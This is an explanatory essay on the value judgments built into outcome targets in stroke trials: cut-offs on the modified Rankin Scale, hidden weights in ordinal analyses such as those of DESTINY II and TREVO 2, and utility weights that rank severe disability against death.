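# Value judgments in how prediction targets are defined: cut-offs, combined outcomes and the ranking of disability against death

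## From a patient's condition to a label

A prediction target is the recorded outcome that people build a model to predict or a system to bring about. A hospital may want to know which patients will recover well from a stroke, but nobody can train a model to predict this until someone has decided what to record for each patient, when to record it, and which entries count as good. Those choices rank some outcomes above others and treat some as equal. People make similar decisions when they judge a treatment, choose the reward that trains an AI system, or score a benchmark. These decisions are unusually easy to see in stroke medicine because most trials there use one short scale that runs from complete recovery to death.

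Three months after a stroke, a woman cannot walk unless someone supports her, and she needs help to wash, dress and use the toilet. She is not bedridden and does not need a nurse around the clock. This puts her at level 4 on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which measures disability after stroke from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A 2024 trial protocol, *Pioglitazone in spontaneous subarachnoid hemorrhage*, counts levels 0 to 3 as a good outcome and levels 4 to 6 as a poor one. That rule puts her in the same class as patients who died, but raising the cut-off by one level would put her in the same class as patients with no symptoms. The consensus recommendations in *Standardized Nomenclature for Modified Rankin Scale Global Disability Outcomes* (2021) include names for all 12 ranges that a single cut through the scale can produce, six on the good side and six on the bad.

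A label is the value the target takes for one case, so this woman's label is "good outcome" or "poor outcome". An endpoint is the outcome that investigators use to judge a treatment in a clinical trial. Dichotomization means using a cut-off to turn a scale with many levels into two classes. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. An mRS level is already a proxy before anyone dichotomizes it, because the woman presumably cares about how her life goes, while the scale mostly tracks how much help she needs.

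### The modified Rankin Scale

In plain words, and following the definitions that Broderick, Adeoye and Elm (2017), in *The Evolution of the Modified Rankin Scale and Its Use*, print, the levels are:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No symptoms |
| 1 | Some symptoms, but carries out all usual activities |
| 2 | Has had to give up some earlier activities, but manages own affairs without help |
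| 3 | Needs some help, but walks unassisted |
| 4 | Cannot walk unassisted and cannot attend to bodily needs without help |
| 5 | Bedridden and incontinent, needs constant nursing care |
| 6 | Dead |

The scale is much older than the trials that now depend on it. Rankin (1957), in *Cerebral vascular accidents in patients over the age of 60. II. Prognosis*, graded the recovery of stroke patients in a Glasgow hospital. According to Strokengine, an online reference on stroke rehabilitation, the original scale had five grades, from no significant disability to severe disability, so every grade described a survivor. In the 1980s Charles Warlow and others revised the scale for the UK-TIA trial, which tested aspirin as a way to prevent strokes. They added grade 0 for people without symptoms, whom the original had left out, and reworded grades 1 and 2, which raters had found ambiguous. The new wording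 referred to the patient's previous activities and was also meant to cover problems with language and thinking. Death has since become level 6, which ranks it as worse than any state of disability, although Strokengine's own table still stops at 5.

A rater assigns a level by interview and does not have to watch the patient perform any task. The rater asks about daily life, including activities outside the home, and chooses a single grade based on the answers and any loss of language or reasoning found on examination. This takes 5 to 15 minutes. A later structured version has five blocks of questions: whether the person needs constant care, whether they need help with basics such as eating and washing, whether they need help with more complex tasks such as shopping and handling money, whether their social and leisure life has changed, and which common stroke symptoms they still have.

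Even so, the wording leaves much to the rater's judgment. Strokengine points out that it is unclear whether walking "without assistance" rules out a walking aid or only another person's arm. Someone who needs help at home but gets about alone with a frame is at level 3 if only a person's help counts as assistance, and arguably at level 4 if the frame counts too. At the lower levels, ratings depend on what the patient did before. Quinn, Taylor-Rowan and colleagues (2017), in *Pre-Stroke Modified Rankin Scale*, note that the scale assumes a comparison with life before the stroke, so two people with the same weak hand can be at levels 1 and 2 if only one of them used to play the violin. Lees, Bath and colleagues (2012), in *Contemporary Outcome Measures in Acute Stroke Research*, observe that whether someone resumes their usual activities can also depend on motivation, earlier social interests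 and even legal permissions.

Unsurprisingly, raters often disagree. Broderick and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of ten studies with 587 patients that found a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.90, so most disagreements are probably between neighbouring levels. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (2025) reports on an international trial in which local investigators interviewed patients and three other raters then scored a video of each interview. The local score matched the median of the three for 829 of 1,117 living patients, or 74%. An error of one level has little effect on an average over the whole scale, but it switches a patient between success and failure if the two levels lie on either side of the cut-off.

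Averaging several raters' scores reduces random error. Lees and colleagues calculate that using four ratings per patient instead of one would raise reliability from 0.46 to 0.77. But more raters cannot recover information that the scale does not record.

### What a level leaves out

*Depression drives perceived quality of life following minor stroke* (2025) describes the standard stroke scales, including the mRS, as heavily weighted toward physical effects, coarse in measuring cognition, and lacking any measure of how patients see their own recovery. The mRS captures language only somewhat better. The rater is supposed to consider it, but everything goes into one grade, so a person who can no longer find words and a person who can no longer use an arm may receive the same level.

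Hild, Foerch and Martinez Oeckel (2026), in *Neuropsychological deficits in patients with favorable outcomes after middle cerebral artery infarction*, studied 105 people who were at level 0 or 1, among the scale's best results, three months after doctors removed a clot from a brain artery. The researchers reached 71 of them by telephone, one to four years after the stroke. Of the 37 with a stroke on the right side of the brain, 9 said they had lost the ability to work, compared with 1 of the 34 with a stroke on the left. Forty of the 71 had already retired or were not working when the stroke happened, so the share among people with a job to lose was presumably higher. The researchers then tested 15 patients with the largest strokes and found mild cognitive impairment in 9 of 10 with right-sided damage and 2 of 5 with left-sided damage. This group was small and chosen for the size of the stroke,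 and a few of the 71 had had another stroke in the meantime, so the figures don't show how common such deficits are at levels 0 and 1 in general. But the difference between the sides fits the researchers' explanation that the scale detects damage to the dominant hemisphere (usually the left, which handles language) more readily than the attention problems that tend to follow damage on the right.

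The method of rating also affects what the score means. In *Validity of the modified Rankin Scale in patients with aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, Nobels-Janssen, Postma and colleagues (2024) had physicians rate 149 people who had survived a bleed around the brain, then randomly assigned half of them to a structured interview and half to rate themselves. The median was level 1 from the physicians and level 2 from both other methods. The physicians' ratings correlated only weakly with a questionnaire score for mental health (−0.29, negative because a higher mRS level is worse), while the interview ratings correlated about twice as strongly (−0.57). A study that defined success as levels 0 to 1 could therefore change its success rate, and to some extent what success means, just by changing the rating method. Patients at level 2 varied especially widely, scoring from very high to very low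 on the quality-of-life questionnaires.

Researchers still use the scale despite these criticisms. Lees and colleagues, writing for a working group of the European Stroke Organisation, call it imperfect but recommend keeping it in its present form, mainly so that researchers can compare new treatments with old ones. Broderick and colleagues add that clinicians and patients easily understand its categories, and that its scores correlate with physical measures such as the volume of dead tissue. These are good reasons for a shared scale, but they don't settle how researchers should use its levels in a study.

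### The choices behind a target

Researchers have to choose a scale before they can choose a cut-off. Lees and colleagues cite a review of 126 stroke trials, published between 2001 and 2006, that together used 47 different outcome measures. The mRS appeared in 64% of the trials, the Barthel Index, which scores ten basic daily activities, in 40%, and a scale of neurological examination findings in 28%. Another option is "home-time", the number of nights in the first 90 days that a patient spends at home or at a relative's home. It is objective and easy to explain, but it measures something different from disability. The woman at level 4 might score well if her daughter takes her in, and badly if she lives alone.

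The label also depends on when patients are assessed. Trials usually assess them at 90 days, although function keeps changing over the first year, as de Havenon, Tirschwell and colleagues note in *Variability of the Modified Rankin Scale Score* (2021). Assessing patients much earlier can understate their disability. In *The reliability of modified Rankin Scale assessed at discharge* (2025), Pożarowszczyk, Nowak and colleagues compared ratings at discharge with ratings one to three weeks later in 109 patients. Of those who went home with a rating of 0 or 1, 21% were rated 2 or worse once they had met the demands of ordinary life. If the assessment is much later, heart attacks, cancers and accidents unrelated to the stroke begin to blur the effect of the treatment. Lees and colleagues accept a later date mainly where strokes are severe or where a treatment does early harm that later recovery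 may outweigh.

Where to put the cut-off is the most visible choice, and trials differ on it. A study may also combine several measures. The 1990s trials of the clot-dissolving drug t-PA, for example, merged four primary outcome scales, including the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), into a single global endpoint.

A label also has to account for death, which is easy to leave out by accident. *A longitudinal study on the impact of stroke patients' perception trajectories* (2026) defines a good prognosis as levels 0 to 2 and a poor one as levels 3 to 5 for its two-class analysis, so a patient who died would fall into neither class. This may hardly matter in a study with few deaths. But suppose that of 100 patients, 50 end at levels 0 to 2, 40 at levels 3 to 5, and 10 die. Then 56% of survivors have a good outcome. If ten of the patients at levels 3 to 5 had also died, the figure would rise to 63%,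 although nobody would have recovered any better.

One definition can involve several of these choices at once. *Infection-triggered encephalopathy syndromes* (2026), a meta-analysis of brain disorders that follow infections, counts a patient as having a good outcome if they reach levels 0 to 2 at any follow-up, on the assumption that patients who regain independence keep it. Levels 3 to 5 count as a poor outcome only from six months onward, and the outcome data exclude patients who were last assessed at those levels before then. Death counts as a poor outcome whenever it happens. Treating good and poor outcomes differently is sensible, since a patient who is disabled at two months may still improve, but it makes the share of good outcomes higher than it would be if every patient's last known level counted.

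### State scores

There is a compact way to see what a target definition does to the levels. Call the number that it assigns to level $k$ the state score $s_k$. Sometimes investigators publish these scores, and more often the scores are only implicit. If a share $p_k$ of patients ends at level $k$, then most summaries of a group's results have the form

$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{6} s_k \, p_k .$$

For a single patient at level $k$ the label is just $s_k$, and $S$ is the average label. (Some summaries do not fit. The median level is one, and the share of good outcomes among survivors is another, because it also divides by the share who survive.) Here are the scores behind four simple targets, arranged so that higher is better:

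| Target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at mRS 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share at mRS 0–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share alive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average level, reversed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first row treats level 3 and death as equally bad, and level 0 and level 2 as equally good. A comparison based on that row therefore counts a patient who walks unaided but needs some help as no better off than a dead one, which few people would agree with. The last row avoids such ties by giving every step the same value. This is also a substantive assumption, because it makes going from some symptoms to none worth as much as going from bedridden to level 4. Investigators can also choose scores to reflect how desirable each state is, and some sets of scores chosen this way give level 5 and death the same score.

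Which of two treatments looks better can depend on the scores. Suppose treatment A moves 10 patients in 100 from level 3 to level 2, while treatment B moves 10 in 100 from level 5 to level 3. Only A increases the share of patients at mRS 0–2, and only B increases the share at mRS 0–4, in each case by ten percentage points. Both treatments improve the average level, B by twice as much as A.

Only the ratios of the gaps between scores affect a comparison. The difference between two groups is $\sum_k s_k (p_k^A - p_k^B)$, and since the shares in each group add up to 1, adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies every difference by that number, so it does not change which group comes out ahead or how many times larger one treatment's benefit is than another's. Scores of 6, 5, 4 and so on down to 0 therefore define the same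 target as scores of 1, 5/6, 4/6 and so on down to 0.

Rearranging the sum makes the gaps explicit. Let $F_k$ be the share of patients at level $k$ or better. Then

$$S^A - S^B = \sum_{k=0}^{5} (s_k - s_{k+1})\,(F_k^A - F_k^B).$$

Each of the six terms is the result for one possible cut through the scale, multiplied by the gap at that cut. The average level weights all six cuts equally, while the share at mRS 0–2 counts only the cut between levels 2 and 3. Under that second target, a treatment's score doesn't change if the woman at level 4 improves to level 3 and can walk unaided, or if she becomes bedridden or dies.

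## Where to cut the scale

Trials regularly use four of the six possible cuts through the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), and the choice mostly depends on how ill the patients are at the start. *Statistical Analysis of the Primary Outcome in Acute Stroke Trials* (Bath, Lees and colleagues, 2012), a summary of a European Stroke Organisation workshop, gives examples of each cut. Later trials fit the same pattern.

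| Good outcome | Who just qualifies | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Someone with symptoms who does everything they used to do | Clot-dissolving drugs soon after a moderate stroke |
| 0–2 | Someone who has given up some activities but needs no help | The same drugs, and removal of clots through a catheter |
| 0–3 | Someone who needs some help but walks unassisted | Feeding methods for patients who cannot swallow, and clot removal after very large strokes |
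| 0–4 | Someone who needs help to walk and wash but not constant nursing | Surgery for life-threatening brain swelling |

One reason to move the cut is statistical. A trial often detects a treatment effect most efficiently when the cut splits its patients roughly in half, so the statistically best cut moves toward death as the trial recruits sicker people. Bath and colleagues also want the cut to matter to patients, carers and society, and they note that people at level 4 may still need institutional care, unlike people at level 3 or better. These considerations can conflict, because recruiting sicker patients changes the statistically best cut but not what life at level 4 is like.

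The cut also varies between trials of the same disease. The pioglitazone trial, which enrols people with a bleed around the brain, counts levels 0 to 3 as good. Another 2024 trial plan for that disease, *Prompt closure versus gradual weaning of external ventricular drain for hydrocephalus*, counts only levels 0 to 2 as favourable and states that it uses two classes for simplicity. Long, de Ruiter and colleagues, in *Opportunities for more powerful statistical analyses of ordinal scales*, reviewed 70 trials in five acute neurological diseases and found notable disagreement about where to cut the scale within the same disease, although the most common cut for the mRS was between levels 2 and 3.

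The labels for these ranges also vary. *Impact of anesthesia methods on functional outcomes in patients* (2026) uses "excellent" only for levels 0 to 1 and calls 0 to 3 "moderate recovery". Mutimer and Campbell (2025), in *Current perspectives on endovascular therapy for large core ischemic stroke*, call 0 to 2 "excellent" and 0 to 3 "good". A reader told only that a treatment increased excellent outcomes therefore can't tell whether the patients could live as they did before.

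### The surgery trials

The choice of cut-off matters most when a treatment keeps people alive with severe disabilities. After a very large stroke in the territory of the middle cerebral artery, swelling can crush the brain against the skull, and about 80% of patients die despite intensive care. In a hemicraniectomy, surgeons temporarily remove a large part of the skull so that the brain can swell outward. This can prevent death, but it doesn't restore the tissue the stroke destroyed.

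Three early trials tested the operation in patients aged 60 or younger. *Hemicraniectomy in Older Patients with Extensive Middle-Cerebral-Artery Stroke* (Jüttler, Unterberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in the pooled results, surgery raised one-year survival from 29% to 78% and the share of patients with mild or moderate disability (levels 2 and 3) from 21% to 43%. About 5% of patients in each group survived at level 5. By subtraction, roughly 3% were at level 4 without surgery and 31% with it. Surgery therefore increased good outcomes by about 50 percentage points if levels 0–4 count as good, but by only 22 if levels 0–3 do.

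A dispute followed over how to classify the survivors, which people could disagree about without disputing the trial data. Puetz and colleagues asked in the title of a 2007 comment what a favourable outcome is, and in 2010 van der Worp and Greving asked in theirs whether survival might be "a fate worse than death".

Jüttler and colleagues then ran DESTINY II, a trial of the same operation in older patients. At 13 German hospitals they randomly assigned 112 people aged 61 to 82 to surgery (49 patients) or to intensive care alone (63 patients), within 48 hours of the first symptoms. They defined success as levels 0 to 4 after six months. The design allowed them to test the result each time another patient reached six months, and they stopped recruiting after 82 patients had done so, because the benefit was already statistically significant. The final analysis covered all 112. Stopping early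 on a good result tends to exaggerate the effect, so the published percentages include a correction:

| Group | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0% | 7% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| Intensive care alone | 0% | 3% | 15% | 13% | 70% |

With the planned cut, 38% of the surgery group and 18% of the control group succeeded (odds ratio 2.91, P = 0.04). With a cut at 0–3, the difference was not significant. An ordinal analysis, which uses the order of all the levels, gave an odds ratio of 3.97 in favour of surgery (P = 0.01). The same data therefore support either "surgery works" or "no significant benefit", depending on whether level 4 counts as success. However, the non-significant result at 0–3 is only weak evidence against a benefit there, because so few patients in either group reached level 3.

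In the table, surgery did better at every cut that separates any patients: 7% against 3% at level 3 or better, 39% against 18% at level 4 or better, and 67% against 30% alive. Every gap in the formula for $S^A - S^B$ therefore multiplies a positive number, so any state scores that follow the order of the scale favour surgery. Someone who thinks the operation did more harm than good on these figures has to reject that order and hold that level 4 or level 5 is worse than death. Someone who regards levels 4, 5 and death as equally bad sees only an uncertain gain of four patients in 100, which may not justify the operation.

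Jüttler and colleagues concede that "favourable" and "unfavourable" are probably the wrong words for this disease, and suggest "acceptable" and "unacceptable" instead. They add that survival with substantial disability may be acceptable to some patients and carers but not to others. The new words make the value judgment more explicit, but they also make a single cut for everyone harder to justify, because whether an outcome is acceptable depends on who is judging it.

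The researchers also asked survivors whether, in hindsight, they consented to the treatment they had received. The answer was yes for 63% of survivors in the surgery group and 53% in the control group. But 25 of the 42 survivors could not answer adequately because of language loss or other deficits, so the researchers asked their carers instead. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the most disabled patients judged their own lives. *Ethical considerations when performing life saving but non restorative neurosurgical intervention* (Honeybul and Ho, 2016) reports a survey of 773 Australian healthcare workers, in which 53% would at first consent to the operation, yet fewer than one in ten considered level 4 acceptable. These answers need not conflict, because someone might accept a risk of level 4 for a chance of something better, though that chance is small in patients over 60.

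As recently as 2026, *Decompressive hemicraniectomy as a salvage therapy in the Neuro-ICU* (Hu, Yang and Li, 2026) counted level 4 as both a favourable and a poor outcome. The paper pooled 14 trials of the operation and defined levels 0 to 4 as favourable and levels 4 to 6 as poor. It justifies the favourable class by saying that people at level 4 can walk without assistance, but the scale defines level 4 as being unable to do so.

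### What a single cut hides

Unlike in DESTINY II, the cuts pointed in different directions in TREVO 2, which compared two devices for pulling clots out of brain arteries. *Adopting a Patient-Centered Approach to Primary Outcome Analysis of Acute Stroke Trials* (Chaisinanunkul, Adeoye and colleagues, 2015) reports that 39.9% of patients treated with the newer device reached levels 0 to 2, compared with 21.8% of those treated with the older one. But 34.1% died with the newer device and 24.1% with the older. The difference in deaths may be partly chance, but an analysis at 0–2 would give the same result even if the difference were entirely real, because that cut puts death in the same class as level 3.

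A short calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Give independence (levels 0 to 2) a score of 1, death a score of 0, and survival at levels 3 to 5 a score of $d$. The newer device left 26.0% of patients in the middle group and the older one 54.1%, so the newer device has the higher average score if

$$0.399 + 0.260\,d > 0.218 + 0.541\,d,$$

which means $d < 0.64$. This value of $d$ is the break-even weight, the state score at which the comparison changes sign. Someone who thinks that life with disability is worth less than about two thirds of an independent life should prefer the newer device on these figures, and someone who values it more highly should prefer the older one. The cut at 0–2 sets $d$ to zero without asking anyone.

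A cut ignores every other step on the scale, so it can also miss benefits. Bath and colleagues calculated how many patients a trial would need for a 90% chance of detecting the benefit of a hypothetical drug that improves the odds of a better outcome by the same ratio at every cut. The trial would need 2,882 patients with a cut at 0–1, 2,116 at 0–2, 1,972 at 0–3 and 2,448 at 0–4, but about 1,550 with any of three methods that keep all seven levels. The example favours those methods because the drug is assumed to help along the whole scale, but the pattern also appears in real data. Chaisinanunkul and colleagues reanalysed eight trials or pooled analyses in which treatment looked better at every cut. The benefit was significant in six of them with ordinal analysis, in four with a cut at 0–1, in four with a cut at 0–2 and in two with a cut at 0–4.

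The results of some well-known trials have depended on how the outcome scale was analysed. ECASS-2, a trial of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, found no significant benefit with its planned cut at 0–1 but would have found one with a cut at 0–2. A safety trial of another drug, tirilazad, showed no significant effect with a cut but significant harm in an ordinal analysis. Reanalyses like these are better evidence that an unlucky choice of cut can decide a trial's result than they are evidence about the drugs, because an analyst who tries enough cuts on finished data will eventually find a significant one by chance.

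### What the levels predict

Following patients for years can show whether a cut discards anything important. In *Ordinal vs dichotomous analyses of modified Rankin Scale, 5-year outcome, and cost*, Ganesh, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues (2018) followed 1,607 people in Oxfordshire who had a stroke caused by a blocked artery. Within three months, 181 had died. Among the survivors, the researchers compared how well the three-month mRS predicted later death, disability and costs when they kept all the levels and when they cut at 0–1 or 0–2.

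Keeping all the levels of the scale gave the best predictions of death or disability after five years. The full scale improved the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of prediction where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by 0.132 over age and sex alone, compared with 0.124 for the cut at 0–2 and 0.080 for the cut at 0–1. The 0–2 cut therefore lost rather little here, and once the researchers excluded people who had needed help before the stroke, the full scale was no longer significantly better than that cut at predicting death. But the 0–2 cut labels levels 3, 4 and 5 as the same failure, even though 11% of patients at level 3 died in the first year, compared with 23% at level 4 and 41% at level 5.

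These results support keeping the levels separate, but they do not support treating them as evenly spaced. The researchers estimated a separate risk for each level, so they did not assume that every step was worth the same.

The choice of cut also affects who can enter a trial. A person who was already at level 3 before the stroke cannot be expected to reach level 2 afterwards, so trials with a cut at 0–2 usually exclude such people. In the Oxfordshire cohort, 17% of three-month survivors had been above level 2 before the stroke and 31% had been above level 1. The share above level 2 was 23% among women and 12% among men, 21% in the more deprived half of the cohort and 11% in the less deprived half, and 38% among those over 85. A trial that excludes these people tests the treatment on patients who are younger, less deprived and more often male than those who will receive it.

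Ordinal analysis removes this reason for exclusion, because it still counts the difference when someone who started at level 3 ends at level 3 instead of 5. Investigators may exclude the same people anyway. DESTINY II counted level 4 as a success, but it enrolled only people who had been at level 0 or 1 before the stroke.

A sliding cut-off is a compromise that sets each patient's target according to how badly off they were at the start. In AbESTT-II, a trial of the drug abciximab, a patient with a mild stroke had to reach level 0 to count as a success, a patient with a moderate one level 0 or 1, and a patient with a severe one level 0, 1 or 2. Bath and colleagues report that this increases statistical power compared with a fixed cut and protects a trial that recruits sicker patients than planned. The sliding cut-off also changes the meaning of success from how patients live to how well they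 did relative to expectations. Two people who both end at level 2 get different labels if one had a mild stroke and the other a severe one.

### Ordinal analysis and its hidden weights

The most common kind of ordinal analysis, the proportional odds model, starts by making every possible cut. The odds of an outcome are the share of patients who have it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Nobody in DESTINY II reached levels 0 to 2 by six months, so only three cuts have anything to compare. The rounded percentages in the trial's table give these odds ratios:

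| Outcome | Surgery | Intensive care alone | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or better | 7% | 3% | 2.4 |
| Level 4 or better | 39% | 18% | 2.9 |
| Alive | 67% | 30% | 4.7 |

The model assumes that the true odds ratio is the same at every cut and that the observed odds ratios differ only by chance. It combines the observed ratios into a weighted average, the common odds ratio, which was 3.97 in the trial's own analysis.

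Long, Wiegers and colleagues (2025), in *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes*, explain that the assumption can fail without invalidating a test of whether a treatment has any effect. If the treatment has none, every odds ratio is 1 and the assumption holds. But if it has an effect, the common odds ratio, which averages across cut-offs, can badly misdescribe it. In RESCUEicp, a trial of skull-opening surgery after brain injury, the common odds ratio favoured surgery, although surgical patients were less likely to make a good recovery and there was some indication that more of them ended up vegetative or severely disabled. Long and colleagues therefore recommend that trials always publish the share of patients at each level of the scale.

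Ordinal analysis uses only the order of the levels, but it still involves value judgments because its result gives some steps more weight than others. Bath and colleagues write that the Mann–Whitney test, a rank test, needs no assumption except that the data can be ordered. This is correct, but only as a condition for the test to be valid.

The test compares every patient in group A with every patient in group B. As *Confounding adjustment performance of ordinal analysis methods in stroke studies* sets out, its summary measure is the probability that the patient from A did better, plus half the probability of a tie:

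$$W = P(A \text{ better}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(\text{tie}).$$

A value of 0.5 means no difference. To find the implied state scores, let $q_k$ be the share of patients at level $k$ when both groups count equally. Give each level a score equal to the share of patients who did worse plus half the share at the same level:

$$r_k = \sum_{j>k} q_j + \tfrac{1}{2} q_k.$$

With these scores, the difference between the two groups' averages is exactly $W - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The gap between neighbouring levels is

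$$r_k - r_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(q_k + q_{k+1}),$$

or half the sum of their shares. A step therefore counts for a lot if many patients ended on either side of it, and for nothing if nobody did.

In DESTINY II the average share was 51.5% for death and 20.5% for level 5, so the step between them counts 36 points. The table below compares the DESTINY II gaps with those for the more typical stroke population in Bath and colleagues' sample-size example, calculated from its control group:

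| Step | DESTINY II | Moderate to severe strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Death to level 5 | 36 | 13 |
| Level 5 to 4 | 22 | 13 |
| Level 4 to 3 | 14 | 20 |
| Level 3 to 2 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Level 2 to 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Level 1 to 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the first population, surviving at level 5 instead of dying counts two and a half times as much as regaining the ability to walk (moving from level 4 to level 3), but in the second it counts only two thirds as much. Life at level 5 is the same in both populations, and the weights differ only because the patients are distributed differently across the levels.

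In DESTINY II, the distribution of outcomes gives a $W$ of about 0.68, and roughly 70% of the advantage over 0.5 comes from the step between level 5 and level 6 (death). Lees and colleagues recommend ordinal analysis, yet they say that every step on the scale except this one is a clinically meaningful difference.

The common odds ratio has the same problem. Long and colleagues note that its test and the rank test give very similar results, so the steps where there are many patients will dominate there too. Comparing average mRS levels avoids weights that shift with the patients, but it treats every step as the same size. In *Weights for ordinal analyses of the modified Rankin Scale in stroke trials*, a later analysis of the Oxfordshire cohort, Ganesh, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues (2020) found that equal steps fit the long-term outcomes poorly. The estimated probability of death, dementia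 or a move to a care home within five years rose from 0.41 at level 2 to 0.73 at level 3, but only to 0.77 at level 4. They propose using such probabilities as weights. This ties the scores to what happens to patients, although someone still has to decide that death, dementia and a move to a care home count equally. Another option is utility weights, which express how desirable people find each state.

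None of this makes ordinal analysis worse than a cut, because a cut puts all the weight on one step, which is harder to defend than any column in the table. When every cut favours the same treatment, the choice of weights affects the apparent size of the benefit but not its direction. The weights determine which treatment looks better in cases like TREVO 2, where a treatment helps at some levels and harms at others.

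### The case for a single cut

Despite these problems, a single cut has advantages, most obviously that the results are easy to understand. In an early trial, for example, alteplase reduced the share of patients who died or had some disability (levels 2 to 6) from 74% to 57%. Bath and colleagues admit that most patients, and many healthcare staff, do not understand odds ratios. A common alternative is the number needed to treat, which is the number of patients doctors must treat for one to benefit. For alteplase this is about 8 with the cut and 3 to 4 with all seven levels. The second figure is lower partly because any improvement of one level or more counts as a benefit, even if the patient does not cross the cut.

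Cuts make results easier to read, which is a good reason to report them but a weak reason to test the treatment with only one. A trial can analyse the whole scale and still publish the shares of patients scoring 0–1, 0–2 and so on. *Statistical analysis plan for the randomized controlled trial Tenecteplase in Wake-up Ischaemic* takes this approach for a trial of tenecteplase in people who wake up with a stroke. The primary outcome is the full scale, and the secondary outcomes include cuts at 0–1 and 0–2 and a sliding cut-off.

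A second defence is that doctors face yes-or-no decisions: a surgeon either opens the skull or doesn't. But having two options doesn't mean that there are only two kinds of result. A family deciding about the operation would presumably want to know that 28% of patients in the surgery group were alive at level 5 after six months, which the trial's success rate of 38% doesn't tell them. (The predicted probability at which a doctor acts is a separate cut-off, and a doctor can set one whatever the scale.)

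The statistical defence is stronger. If a treatment moves many patients across one particular step and has little effect elsewhere, a cut at that step detects the benefit better than an analysis of the whole scale, which dilutes it. Hemicraniectomy may be such a treatment, since it brings many patients to a fair outcome and few to an excellent one. But the investigators have to know the right step in advance. Bath and colleagues think that the planners of ECASS-2 chose badly because they misjudged how ill the patients would be. Even a correct prediction only identifies the step where the effect is easiest to see, which may not be the step patients care about most.

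Cuts also make it easier to combine trials. *Functional Benefit and Safety of Adjunctive Intra-Arterial Thrombolysis After Successful Endovascular Thrombectomy* (2026) covers nine trials of giving a clot-dissolving drug directly into the artery after clot removal. The trials had analysed the full scale with statistics that were too dissimilar to pool, but the reviewers could combine the share of patients at levels 0 to 1, which had the same meaning in every trial. This is a practical reason to report a common cut, but publishing counts for every level would solve the problem just as well and let reviewers apply any scores they liked.

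### What trials use now

Most recent trials in this field use the full order of their outcome scale in at least one analysis. In the review of 70 trials published from 2015 to 2023, Long and colleagues found that 46 did so, while 22 only dichotomized the scale. Stroke trials used the full order more often, at 29 of 36. Some trials still use a single cut for their primary outcome. The 2024 protocol *Effect of early vs. delayed extubation on functional outcome among patients*, for a trial of when to remove the breathing tube after clot removal, defines success as levels 0 to 2.

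Guidance, like practice, has moved towards using the full mRS. In 2001 the European Medicines Agency asked researchers who analysed the mRS ordinally to analyse a second scale as well, a request that Lees and colleagues rejected as counterintuitive. In 2025 Long and colleagues cited the US Food and Drug Administration in support of exploring the full scale even when the primary analysis uses a cut. Savitz, Samaniego and colleagues report in *Updated Priorities for Cerebroprotection Trials* that a workshop of stroke researchers advised that trials of drugs that protect brain tissue include patient-centred outcomes and outcomes for specific functions, which no cut on the mRS can supply.

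Recent trials of clot removal after very large strokes have used different primary endpoints. Of the six that Mutimer and Campbell describe, published from 2022 to 2024, four used an ordinal analysis of the mRS, RESCUE-Japan LIMIT used a cut at 0–3, and TESLA used utility weights. Across all six, clot removal raised the share of patients at levels 0 to 3 by 16.9 percentage points and the share at 0 to 2 by 11.2. It also reduced the share at level 5 from 20.6% to 12.2%. Deaths fell too, so readers can conclude that the treatment helped without deciding whether level 5 is better than death. A cut at 0–1 would have been a poor choice for these patients, because few people reach those levels after such a large stroke. *Endovascular Thrombectomy for Acute Stroke with a Large Ischemic Core* pooled three of the trials, with 1,010 patients, and found a clear benefit at 0–2 and 0–3 but no significant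 benefit at 0–1.

TESLA was the only one of the six trials without a significant result on its primary endpoint. The utility weights were probably not the reason, because an ordinal analysis of the same trial was also inconclusive (odds ratio 1.40, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.16). The move away from cut-offs also did not bring in the people whom cut-offs tend to exclude. Five of the six trials still required patients to have been at level 0 or 1 before the stroke, and the sixth, TENSION, also admitted those at level 2.

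## How severe disability is ranked against death

The modified Rankin Scale (mRS) ranks death as worse than level 5, at which a person is bedridden and incontinent and needs constant nursing. Researchers can depart from this ranking by scoring the levels with utility weights, which put full health at 1, death at 0 and any state that people consider worse than death below 0. The weights for levels 4 and 5 then determine whether keeping a severely disabled person alive counts as a gain, a harm or neither.

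### Where utility weights come from

In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in that state. Someone who answers "four" gives the state a weight of 4/10, or 0.4. People who would rather die at once than live in the state need a different question. Suppose someone thinks that eight years in the state followed by two years in full health would be as good as immediate death. If the weight is $w$, then $8w + 2 = 0$, so $w = -0.25$. This method can produce large negative weights (one year in the state followed by nine in full health gives −9), so researchers usually rescale or cap them. Researchers have done this in different ways, and the choice affects how far below death the worst states are ranked.

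In a person trade-off, participants choose between programmes that help other people. One might give an extra year of life to 1,000 healthy people, and another might give it to a larger number of people at level 4. If a participant thinks the programmes are equally good when the second helps 2,500 people, the weight for level 4 is 1,000/2,500, again 0.4. These answers reflect judgments about fairness as well as about the state itself. A participant who believes every life deserves the same protection may consider the programmes equally good only when each helps 1,000 people, which gives level 4 a weight of 1 even if she would dread living that way.

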